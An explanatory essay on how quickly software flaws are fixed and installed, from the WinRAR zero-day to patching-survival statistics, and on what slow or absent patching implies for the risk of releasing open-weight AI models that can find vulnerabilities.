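# How Patchable Software Really Is: Slow Updates, Devices That Cannot Be Fixed, and the Risk from Open AI Models

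## Why cyber harm is thought easy to remedy

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or a piece of hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Software makers issue patches constantly, and most people know them as the updates their phones install overnight. Computing therefore has a reputation as a field where problems end once someone rewrites the faulty code.

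Software's reputation for being easy to fix affects the debate over whether developers should release AI models openly. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model (its "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves), and nobody can recall them afterwards. People who weigh the dangers of such a release often compare misuse in biology with misuse in computing. They tend to worry less about computing, partly because computers can be patched, unlike human bodies. Whether they are right depends mostly on facts about patches that have little to do with AI.

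### One flaw, from discovery to fix

WinRAR is a Windows program for packing and unpacking compressed files. It has over half a billion users, according to TechSpot's *Security flaw in WinRAR allows malware to install at Windows startup*. On 18 July 2025 the security company ESET noticed a malicious archive file and found that it exploited a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw that attackers were using before any fix existed. A Russia-aligned group that ESET calls RomCom was sending the file, disguised as a job applicant's CV, to financial, manufacturing, defence and logistics companies in Europe and Canada. As far as ESET could tell from its monitoring, none of the intended victims fell for it.

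ESET reported the flaw to WinRAR's developer on 24 July. The developer fixed it in a test version the same day and released the finished version on 30 July. From then on the flaw was an n-day, meaning a flaw that is already public or fixed but still present on some machines. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching a given machine. For WinRAR, its length depends on the user, because the program does not update itself, as TechSpot pointed out. Each user has to hear of the new version, download it and install it. Some of the people exposed may never have heard of WinRAR, because other products contain its unpacking code and need their own updates.

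On 12 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers are using it. Federal civilian agencies had until 2 September to deal with this one, according to its official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-8088* (2025). That was 34 days after the finished fix came out and 46 days after ESET first saw the attack. The same CISA notice added a flaw in Microsoft Excel whose number dates it to 2007.

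The catalogue exists because nobody can patch everything at once. When CISA set it up in 2021, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, according to *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established it, so it made sense for agencies to patch those first. Toulas (2026) reported in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* that a new directive replaced BOD 22-01 in June 2026 and cut some deadlines to three days. Agencies now also weigh whether a machine is reachable from the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. The catalogue continues, and held 1,814 flaws on 5 December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. Its deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies and are advice for everyone else.

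Attacks continued after WinRAR fixed the flaw. ESET had known of two groups using it. Six months after the fix, Google's researchers had traced attacks to at least eight groups, including four sponsored by the Russian state and three that were financially motivated, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect*. Part of the increase may come from more people looking for such attacks, and Google did not say how many attacks there had been. But attackers plainly still found enough old copies of WinRAR to make the attacks worthwhile, and ready-made tools, public by then, kept the effort small.

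In one respect, WinRAR is easier to update than firmware, because it runs on ordinary computers, whose owners can install what they like. Firmware is software built into a device. It runs on embedded systems, which are the computers inside pumps, routers, controllers and other equipment. Many of these have no screen to announce an update and no one responsible for checking for one.

### Three claims about patches

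The clearest account of why software counts as the easy case comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wanted to know when publishing research that could help attackers helps defenders more. Much of their answer turns on whether an effective defence exists and on how much it costs to spread it to everyone who needs it. Software does well on both counts, they argued, for reasons that come to three claims:

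1. Patches are often easy to create, and makers can often produce one in a matter of weeks.
2. Patches fully resolve the flaw.
3. Patches spread easily. Downloaded software often updates itself over the internet, and a fix to a website takes effect at once.

They added that attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, since finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Together, these points make a reasonable case for telling the public about flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

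They first drew a contrast with biology. Publishing research usually helps people protect themselves, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and they gave HIV as an example. Research that helps someone make such a virus does little for the people who would have to defend against it.

The first and third claims are qualified with "often", but the second is unqualified. Shevlane and Dafoe cited no measurements for any of the three, and they hardly needed to, because they used software only as a familiar comparison for their real subject. The WinRAR flaw fits the first claim easily and the third poorly, though a single flaw can't confirm or refute either claim. The next sections test the claims in turn.

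Shevlane and Dafoe's paper warned against carrying software's habits of disclosure over to AI research, so it would be unfair to call them complacent about cyber risk from AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and both the company and its critics argued in terms borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling the maker of a flawed product first and the public later. One of two students who built and published their own version of GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month. That wait is sensible if a patch can be ready by then. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that much AI misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and that no one can patch those. This contrast with software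 supports their warning only if software is easy to fix.

Another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples is relevant to firmware. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, but this was expensive and someone would have had to do it by hand in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this case with software. But a controller in a substation also runs software, and if it cannot fetch its own updates, fixing it looks much more like changing locks than updating ordinary software.

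Writers still contrast software with biology. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, wrote that specialists can often analyse and patch software flaws "on compressed schedules", while assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, which deals with gaps in the checks that DNA makers run on the orders they receive, says that some of those gaps may have no patch and that people cannot change their biology as they might change their operating system.

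Trump and colleagues also described a case that complicates the simple version of this contrast. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to a model that finds software flaws, and reported that they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Trump and colleagues observed that at this scale, flaws can be found faster than institutions can check and repair them. Fixing 10,000 flaws is hard even if each patch is easy to write.

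### Marginal risk and the ease of defence

A second, more careful argument is similarly reassuring. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. A model that repeats what a web search would find adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

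Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Patchability bears on the fifth step, "ease of defense". Defences improve as attackers do, so a new risk matters less if defenders can readily meet it, and the same models may help them do so.

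The paper examined two cases. For the alteration of photographs to make sexual images of people without their consent, it found considerable marginal risk and no plausible defence that looked easy. For the automated discovery of software flaws, it found the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had free tools for the purpose, and its authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. Closed models were not a clear solution either, because a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the software's owner. Language models were already extending a widely used program that tests code for flaws, and defenders had better access than attackers to the systems under attack.

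This verdict covers only finding flaws, as of February 2024, not cyber risk as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues noted that writing malware would need a separate analysis, and complained that researchers tend to lump such threats together. They said the verdict depends on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, including tools built on open models, and investing in their use. It also depends on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improve.

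The assumption about access is the one most visibly in doubt. An arrangement like Glasswing deliberately gives defenders access first, but that advantage lasts only until comparable models are free to download. By late 2025, open models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted the warning to mean that strong offensive capabilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users, and agreed.

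Investment has had less attention but may matter more. The framework's cyber entry defines ease of defence as finding flaws, spotting attacks and analysing malware. It lists patching among the existing defences, with the remark that it depends on the defender's resources. It does not cover how long a fix takes to reach the machines that need it, or whether it reaches them at all. A hospital with excellent tools for finding flaws but no permission to alter its equipment would satisfy the first assumption and gain very little from it.

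A later 2024 review by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA's *Public Safety*, was less conclusive. It found that the marginal cyber risk of open weights "remains unclear" and probably varies with the kind of attack and the skill of the attacker. It also listed benefits to defenders, such as letting a firm run an open model on sensitive data without sending the data to anyone else. Researchers have continued to assess marginal risk since then. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared the company's own open-weight model with existing ones, and gave the comparison extra weight because a developer can do so little after release. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

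Shevlane and Dafoe also objected in principle to the argument that a publication adds little to what is already public. They held that researchers should disregard it when deciding whether to publish, and ask instead what rule the whole field ought to follow. Much the same concern applies to model releases. Marginal risk is a good measure for judging a single release but a poor one for judging a policy, because a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can all pass the test and together raise the baseline risk substantially.

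### Three meanings of "reversible"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "reversible", which, applied to cyber harm, can mean that someone can fix the flaw, that someone can undo the damage, or that someone can take away the attacker's capability.

WinRAR's July 2025 release, for example, fixed a security flaw. Once a user installs it, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw on that machine.

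Patching software does not undo the damage already done. The groups Google tracked included spies targeting Ukrainian military and government bodies. Suppose one of them copied a ministry's documents in October and the ministry installed the new WinRAR in November. Even if the patch worked perfectly, a foreign intelligence service would still have the documents. Other kinds of damage can be repaired with some effort, such as by restoring files from a backup or changing stolen passwords.

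The developer of a closed model can limit an attacker's capability by cutting off access to the model, although any exploit the attacker has already written will still work. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do even this. It can stop offering the download, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing copies remain and users can share them. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, in 2023, for approved users only, but the weights were soon circulating publicly. The difficulty of recalling a model is hardly disputed. NTIA concluded that reversing a release is not feasible, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the spread of open models as quick and irreversible.

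Shevlane and Dafoe's three claims are only about closing flaws, but they matter to the argument over open weights because the first kind of reversibility can make up for the lack of the third. If makers fixed every flaw completely and everywhere within weeks, a tool for attacking known flaws would keep running out of targets, and it would matter much less that nobody could recall it. But the tool keeps working against a machine for as long as the machine stays unpatched, even if that is ten years.

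## Writing and releasing a fix

Shevlane and Dafoe's first two claims were that patches are often easy to create and that they fully resolve the flaw. WinRAR's fix took less than a week. Researchers can check how typical that is, at least for open-source software, because its code and change history are public.

### From private report to release

A repair usually starts with a private report to the software's maintainers, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first. The maintainers reproduce the fault and decide whether it is a security problem. One of them changes the code, and someone tests that the change closes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The finder and the maintainers agree on when to publish the details, which is called coordinated disclosure. Publication normally comes with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. According to Lin, Adams and Hassan's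 *On the Coordination of Vulnerability Fixes*, the organisations that assign these numbers also inform the companies whose software is affected. The last step is to release a numbered version that users can install.

Any of these steps can stall. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,951 published flaws that had left earlier traces on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. For 15.4% of them, at least a year passed between the first trace and the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The paper also reviews the history of 94 of these slow cases.

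The developers of Glances, a system monitor, acknowledged a report in February 2017 and scheduled the fix for an upcoming version, then repeatedly postponed it until July 2021. A maintainer of Etherpad, an online text editor, wrote "I'm not clever enough to resolve this" and asked for help, and the patch took 17 months. The Update Framework, a system for securing software updates, had a first patch in June 2019, but nobody was free to write the tests, and its manager asked whether an intern could write them. The project merged the finished fix that October.

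In most of the 94 cases, though, writing the fix was the quick part. The median time to patch was nine days, while the median time to public disclosure was 619. In 65 cases, the official record appeared long after the maintainers had fixed the flaw, usually with no explanation in the project's discussions. Sridharkumar and colleagues picked these cases for their slowness, so the 619-day median doesn't show how long disclosure usually takes. Late disclosure does harm even when a fix is available, because a company that relies on the database to decide what to patch may not realise that an update it skipped fixed a security flaw. More generally, Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter (2026), in *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9*, found that the average time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from over 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024.

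A finished fix can also remain unreleased. In February 2026 Anthropic described several flaws its models had found, including one in Ghostscript, a program that processes documents for printing. Joe (2026), a contributor to a public security mailing list, looked for the fixes and found Ghostscript's in the project's code. The latest official release dated from the previous September, so anyone who installed it still got the flaw.

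### How long fixes take

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) matched 3,094 published flaws in 682 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. The data are old, ending in 2016, but they support the first claim fairly well. The median security fix changed only seven lines of code, compared with 16 for an ordinary bug fix. Maintainers had fixed 78.8% of the flaws by the day the public learned of them, including 88.1% of the high-severity flaws but only 58.8% of the low-severity ones.

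Of the remaining fifth, about a quarter (26.4%) were still open 30 days after disclosure, or roughly one in 18 of the whole sample. The true share must be higher, because Li and Paxson found flaws through their fixes and so left out any that were never fixed. Early repair of open-source software also gives attackers who watch the public code a head start, since over half of the fixes were visible there more than a week before the announcement.

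A newer study found much slower fixes, though most of the difference probably comes from what it timed. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) covered some 22,700 flaws in 9,800 projects and put the median time to fix at 34 days, with a 20% chance that a flaw would still be open after 150 days. Przymus and colleagues measured from the first public trace of a flaw anywhere to the last change mentioning it in a given project. Their figure therefore includes follow-up changes, and projects that had to adopt a fix somebody else had written. They also counted only fixes made within a year, so their results understate how long the slowest fixes take.

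Projects with over a thousand contributors took a median of 68 days to produce a fix, against 24 to 28 for smaller ones. This may be because large projects have more code to check before they can change anything. Projects with regular activity did much better than those that went months without a change.

Actively maintained software often gets a fix in "a matter of weeks", but other software may not. In 16 of the 94 slow cases that Sridharkumar and colleagues read, the project had become inactive. A product whose maker has disappeared may never get a fix.

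### Fixes to shared components

Most programs include components that other people wrote. WinRAR's unpacking code is one such component. If a component has a flaw, its maintainers can fix only the component itself. The developers of every product that contains it then have to adopt the new version, test that nothing has broken, and publish their own release. Developers of products built on those products have to do the same.

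*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) measured how far such flaws spread. Maven Central is a public archive from which programmers download components written in Java. In a sample of about 4.1 million releases, only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but another 46.8% had one through the components they relied on. On average, almost 18,000 releases depended directly on a flawed component, and about 143,000 more depended on those. One seven-line fix can therefore require thousands of further releases, from developers who may not know that the component is in their product. Those who do know often hesitate to update because they fear the new version will break something.

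The 46.8% figure overstates the danger because a product may never use the faulty part of a component, in which case the flaw may be harmless there, and because the archive holds old releases as well as current ones. Ul Haq and colleagues also reported an average patch time of around 1,700 days, counted from the first release that contained the flaw, which was often long before anyone knew about it. That average measures how long flaws exist and is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers respond to a report.

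### Fixes that do not hold

Li and Paxson also tested something close to Shevlane and Dafoe's second claim by looking for flaws that needed more than one change. Many of these cases were harmless, such as a single fix that the developer had split into pieces. They set aside the fixes completed within a day and closely read 50 of the remaining 440 cases. From these cases, they estimated that about 7% of all security fixes left part of the flaw open and about 5% introduced a new error.

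Both figures are probably underestimates, since Li and Paxson could find a second change only if its description referred to the first. Repairing an incomplete fix typically took another half a year. During that time, users who had updated promptly were still exposed but had good reason to think they were protected. New errors took about a month to correct, but people who have had an update break something are slower to install later ones.

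Sridharkumar and colleagues found incomplete fixes in ten of their 94 cases. In July 2019, someone reported a flaw in ftp-srv, a component programmers use to build file-transfer servers, and included a video demonstrating it. A fix followed two days later, but in December 2020 another contributor found that the flaw was still there. The maintainers made a second fix within days, and a user replied that it still didn't seem to work.

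A correct fix can still fail if computers accept the old version. Secure Boot is a feature of modern PCs that allows only software with a trusted digital signature to run at start-up. A patch replaces a flawed start-up file, but the old file's signature remains valid until someone revokes the file by adding it to a list of files that the computer must refuse. Microsoft patched one such flaw in Windows in January 2022, but in March 2023 ESET reported that malware called BlackLotus was using it to get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. The attackers supplied their own copy of the old file, which had not yet been revoked. Revoking a file like this is awkward because it can also stop older recovery disks from starting.

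By Li and Paxson's figures, more than nine in ten fixes close the flaw. That is a good record, but it is well short of "fully", and defenders can't easily tell which fixes have failed.

### The backlog from AI discovery

All of these measurements come from a time when finding a flaw took skilled work. AI has since made it easy. By 9 November 2026, the public catalogue had gained 93,450 flaws that year, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, had raised its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000.

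In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, chief information security officer at the Center for Internet Security, notes that some of the growth comes from old flaws receiving numbers for the first time. FIRST also estimated that only about 7% of the new entries were under attack or likely to be, so the amount of urgent patching had hardly changed. Atkinson largely accepts this but points out that somebody still has to identify the 7%. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in other critical software.

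As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates, which are possible flaws that may not have been checked yet. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed figures for May of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Between May and November, the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled.

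Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed it and reached a bleaker count, which Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger had 217 findings marked as fixed, another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers, and 193 that had not yet been sent. Since September, the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. Garrity concluded that fixing had stalled.

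The ledger is good evidence that reports are arriving much faster than repairs, but it doesn't reliably measure the pace of repair. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that Anthropic's summary page gave 421 patches where the ledger gave 202. By November the summary page's count had risen by 208 to 629, while the ledger's had risen by 15. Either the ledger lags badly or the two count different things, and in both cases "stalled" is too strong. The number of ledger entries marked as reported but unfixed also more than doubled between September and November, so many maintainers had probably had their reports for only a few weeks.

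The figure of 217 has two other limits. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Also, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and some of those are false alarms, which need no patch.

The ledger also cannot show whether anyone has installed a patch. Anthropic cautions that "patched" means only that maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have widely installed.

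In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic attributed the backlog to the confirmation step, saying it was limited by how many findings people could check. The service it launched, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that sign up. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

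Early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggest that checking reports takes substantial work. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and were still assessing nine. Severity ratings also need checking. In September, among the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

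So far the backlog has not led to widespread attacks on these flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. But keeping a flaw private protects users only until someone else finds it. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because they or someone else had already found them. An attacker with a capable model could find such flaws too. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That would be tight for a project that takes 34 days, which Przymus and colleagues found to be typical.

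### Fixes written by AI

AI can already find flaws and write patches for them. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and 18 real flaws besides. The average cost was about $152 per completed task. According to Atkinson, 11 of the 18 real flaws received patches. That is an impressive share for systems working unaided, but they still found more flaws than they fixed, even though the contest rewarded repair. Patches protect users only if they are accepted, and Atkinson does not say how many of the 11 the projects' maintainers accepted.

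Large companies now fix their own products much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing for some time. The Next Web reported that Oracle had also moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These figures suggest that the backlog is much more manageable where one organisation owns the code, pays the people who test it and decides when to release, though none of them is a count of AI-written patches.

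Open-source projects have fewer of these advantages. The security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the internet, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Including a fix with a report saves maintainers some work, but if the typical fix is seven lines long, writing it was seldom most of the work. Maintainers still have to check that the patch closes the whole flaw and breaks nothing, and Li and Paxson's failure rates show that people get this wrong fairly often even with their own patches.

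The 94 slow cases give a rough idea of how much a ready-made patch would help. Lack of expertise delayed two of them, and lack of time or people delayed four. A good patch with tests might have sped up most of those six. In 27 cases the maintainers had put other work first or doubted that the flaw mattered, so a patch would have helped only if it came with a convincing argument. The 16 inactive projects often had nobody to accept a patch.

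## How fast fixes are installed, and why many are late

Shevlane and Dafoe's third claim, that patches spread easily, is largely true of the browser on a home laptop. On a hospital's servers, however, someone has to test the update, get permission to take each server offline, install the patch and restart the server. Patching speeds therefore vary enormously, and an average can hide the slowest machines, which attackers can still break into years later.

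### Half-lives and tails

A survival curve, S(t), shows the share of affected machines still unpatched t days after a fix comes out. It starts at 100% and falls as people install the fix. The half-life is the time S(t) takes to reach 50%.

In the simplest case, every unpatched machine has the same small chance of getting the fix on any given day, however long it has already waited. If that chance is about 1 in 144, then

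S(t) = e^(−t/144)

and the half-life is 144 × ln 2, or about 100 days. After one year, 8% of machines are unpatched. After two years the figure is under 1%, and after five years it is about three in a million. A flaw like this more or less dies out.

Now suppose that 15% of machines never get the fix, while the other 85% get it at the same pace as before:

S(t) = 0.15 + 0.85 e^(−t/144)

The half-life rises only a little, to 128 days. But 22% of machines are still unpatched after one year and 16% after two, and the unpatched share never falls below 15%. The last two rows of the table show two ways to improve this.

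| Case | Half-life | Unpatched after one year | Unpatched after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine gets the fix eventually | 100 days | 8% | under 1% |
| 15% never get it | 128 days | 22% | 16% |
| 15% never get it, and the rest get it twice as fast | 64 days | 16% | 15% |
| 7.5% never get it, and the rest get it at the original pace | 112 days | 15% | 8% |

Patching twice as fast halves the half-life but hardly changes the share of machines still unpatched after two years. Halving the share that never get the fix cuts that two-year figure roughly in half, with little effect on the half-life. The speed of patching is therefore the main limit on attacks in a flaw's first month, while attacks two years later can reach only the machines that never get the fix. Estimating the harm a freely downloadable attack tool could do over several years requires knowing how many such machines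 there are, and the median patching time gives almost no information about that.

Real patching curves do have long tails. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, cite an analysis of almost 300 companies by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. The companies fixed half of their flaws within 100 days of discovery and three quarters within 392 days. If they had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 100 days, they would have reached three quarters by day 200. They had clearly slowed down a lot, though we can't tell from two data points whether they would ever have fixed the last quarter.

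### How quickly organisations fix exploited flaws

The best recent figures are for flaws in the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. They come from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, the American telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Across more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 in the previous edition, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

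The 43-day median must cover only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. They had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws by the end of the period, so 43 days can't be the time taken to fix half of all the flaws. An organisation that patched one flaw in four within a week and ignored the others would have a median of at most seven days, and it could lower that median further by giving up on its hardest cases.

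The share of flaws fixed has a different weakness. Any unfixed flaw that CISA listed in late October 2025 presumably lowers the share, even though organisations had only days to deal with it.

The rise from 32 days may also partly reflect a difference in which flaws were counted. According to ASIS International, Verizon's 2025 report gave a median of 32 days for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls, gateways and similar machines that connect an organisation to the internet. Organisations fully fixed 54% of those flaws. If the new figure covers all KEV flaws, the two medians describe different groups of flaws, although Verizon treats the medians as comparable.

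"Fully" is also a strict standard. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and had done nothing about 16%. Patching 990 of 1,000 laptops counts as a partial fix, and so does patching ten. These percentages count flaws rather than machines, so they don't show how many machines remain exposed.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* does this. Qualys sells software that scans for unpatched machines, and it supplied Verizon with over a billion records from four years. The paper counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case and includes cases that were never fixed. This table gives the percentage of cases still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October, so "2025" is the period that Verizon's report covers.

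| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The half-life in 2025 works out at roughly 17 days, which is quick, but 9% of cases, or about 47 million, were still open after a year. If organisations had kept up the pace they managed between days 7 and 28, fewer than one in 100,000 would have remained open. Between days 280 and 364, the share still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. That looks much more like the curve with a permanent remainder than the one that falls to zero.

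Verizon's 26% and the 91% of cases that Qualys' customers closed can both be true. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting a patch, an organisation with 14 affected machines would patch all of them only 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, because organisations tend to patch many machines together, but it shows how a small share of unpatched machines can leave most organisations with at least one vulnerable machine.

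Qualys' data also show that a manager who tracks only the median can miss a rise in the share of cases left open for a long time. For cases that organisations eventually closed, the median time from detection to closure was nine days in both 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the share of cases still open after a year rose from 5.1% to 9.0%.

Both companies blame the volume of work. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. Qualys' total rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million cases to 527 million. Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, notes in the summary *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organisations closed more cases than ever before and still fell behind. Some of the growth in Qualys' total comes from watching more machines, so the work per organisation grew by less than 78%.

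These figures end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Maintainers are only now working through reports of those flaws, and each fix they finish gives organisations another update to install.

Abbasi also reports Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit on any process that waits for human decisions. The share of cases still open a week after a scanner first found the flaw stayed between 58% and 63% in all four years. These figures are averages over very different kinds of equipment, some of which organisations patch much faster, so they are better evidence of how organisations currently work than of what they could achieve.

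The share still open after 90 days is less certain than the table suggests. The table puts it at 21%, but elsewhere in the same publication Qualys puts it at about 12%. Qualys warns of slight differences because it counted the years differently, but this gap is larger than that. It may arise partly because the lower figure covers only critical flaws. Flaws that CISA listed late in the year were also observed for less time, which makes the share look slightly smaller than it is. Organisations that pay for a scanner also probably patch better than those that don't.

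Tenable, another scanning company, reports worse figures. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorted KEV flaws by product type, and in nearly every category more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched. Development tools were the worst category. Comparing by category gives specialised server products as much weight as software that runs on every laptop, which may explain part of the gap between Tenable's and Qualys's figures.

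### What a backlog can show

A third kind of figure describes the age of all the flaws open on a single day. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports on 1,293 customers of Detectify, a company that tests internet-facing systems. Of the serious flaws open at the time of Detectify's snapshot, 86% in the United States, 92% in Britain and 97% in the Nordic countries had been there for more than 90 days.

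Those percentages don't mean that organisations usually take more than 90 days to fix a flaw, because the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely it is to be counted in a snapshot. Suppose ten flaws appear every day, and an organisation fixes nine of them after ten days and leaves the tenth open for 1,000 days. On any given day, 90 of the quick ones and 1,000 of the slow ones will be open, and 910 of the slow ones will be over 90 days old. So 83% of the backlog is more than 90 days old, even though the organisation fixes nine flaws in ten within ten days.

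Detectify's Nordic customers had the oldest backlog, but they had closed 31.9% of all the serious flaws the company had ever reported to them, compared with 20.7% for American customers and 18.6% for British ones. The Nordic customers presumably fix the easier flaws, which leaves the harder ones in the backlog.

But those closure rates are low, and the same distortion doesn't affect them. Within 90 days of detection, consumer goods companies had resolved 46.2% of their serious flaws, banks and other financial firms 30.6%, and public bodies 8.3%. Some of the rest may be on unimportant systems, behind other protections or on machines due for retirement, so leaving them open can be reasonable. Zorz suggests checking whether anyone decided to leave each old flaw open.

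### Updates that install themselves

Patching is fast when it needs no decision from the user. Browsers download updates in the background and install them at the next restart, and many phones install theirs overnight. Cloud services are faster still for users, because when a webmail company patches its servers, all its customers get the fix without doing anything. Shevlane and Dafoe's third claim describes these cases well.

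*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed patches for 1,593 flaws in ten popular desktop programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. Median patching times were significantly shorter for programs with automatic updates and for computers belonging to security analysts. When two programs shared flawed code, their fixes could come out up to 118 days apart, so a user could patch one program and still have the same flaw in the other.

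Automation now fixes flaws quickly in laptops, desktops and the programs on them. Qualys followed 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used, and for these machines and programs the median time to fix was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws that affected millions of machines. For servers and network equipment, it was often many months: 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 days for one in the software on Cisco's network equipment. Organisations can rarely restart such machines without interrupting somebody's work, and often have to update them by hand.

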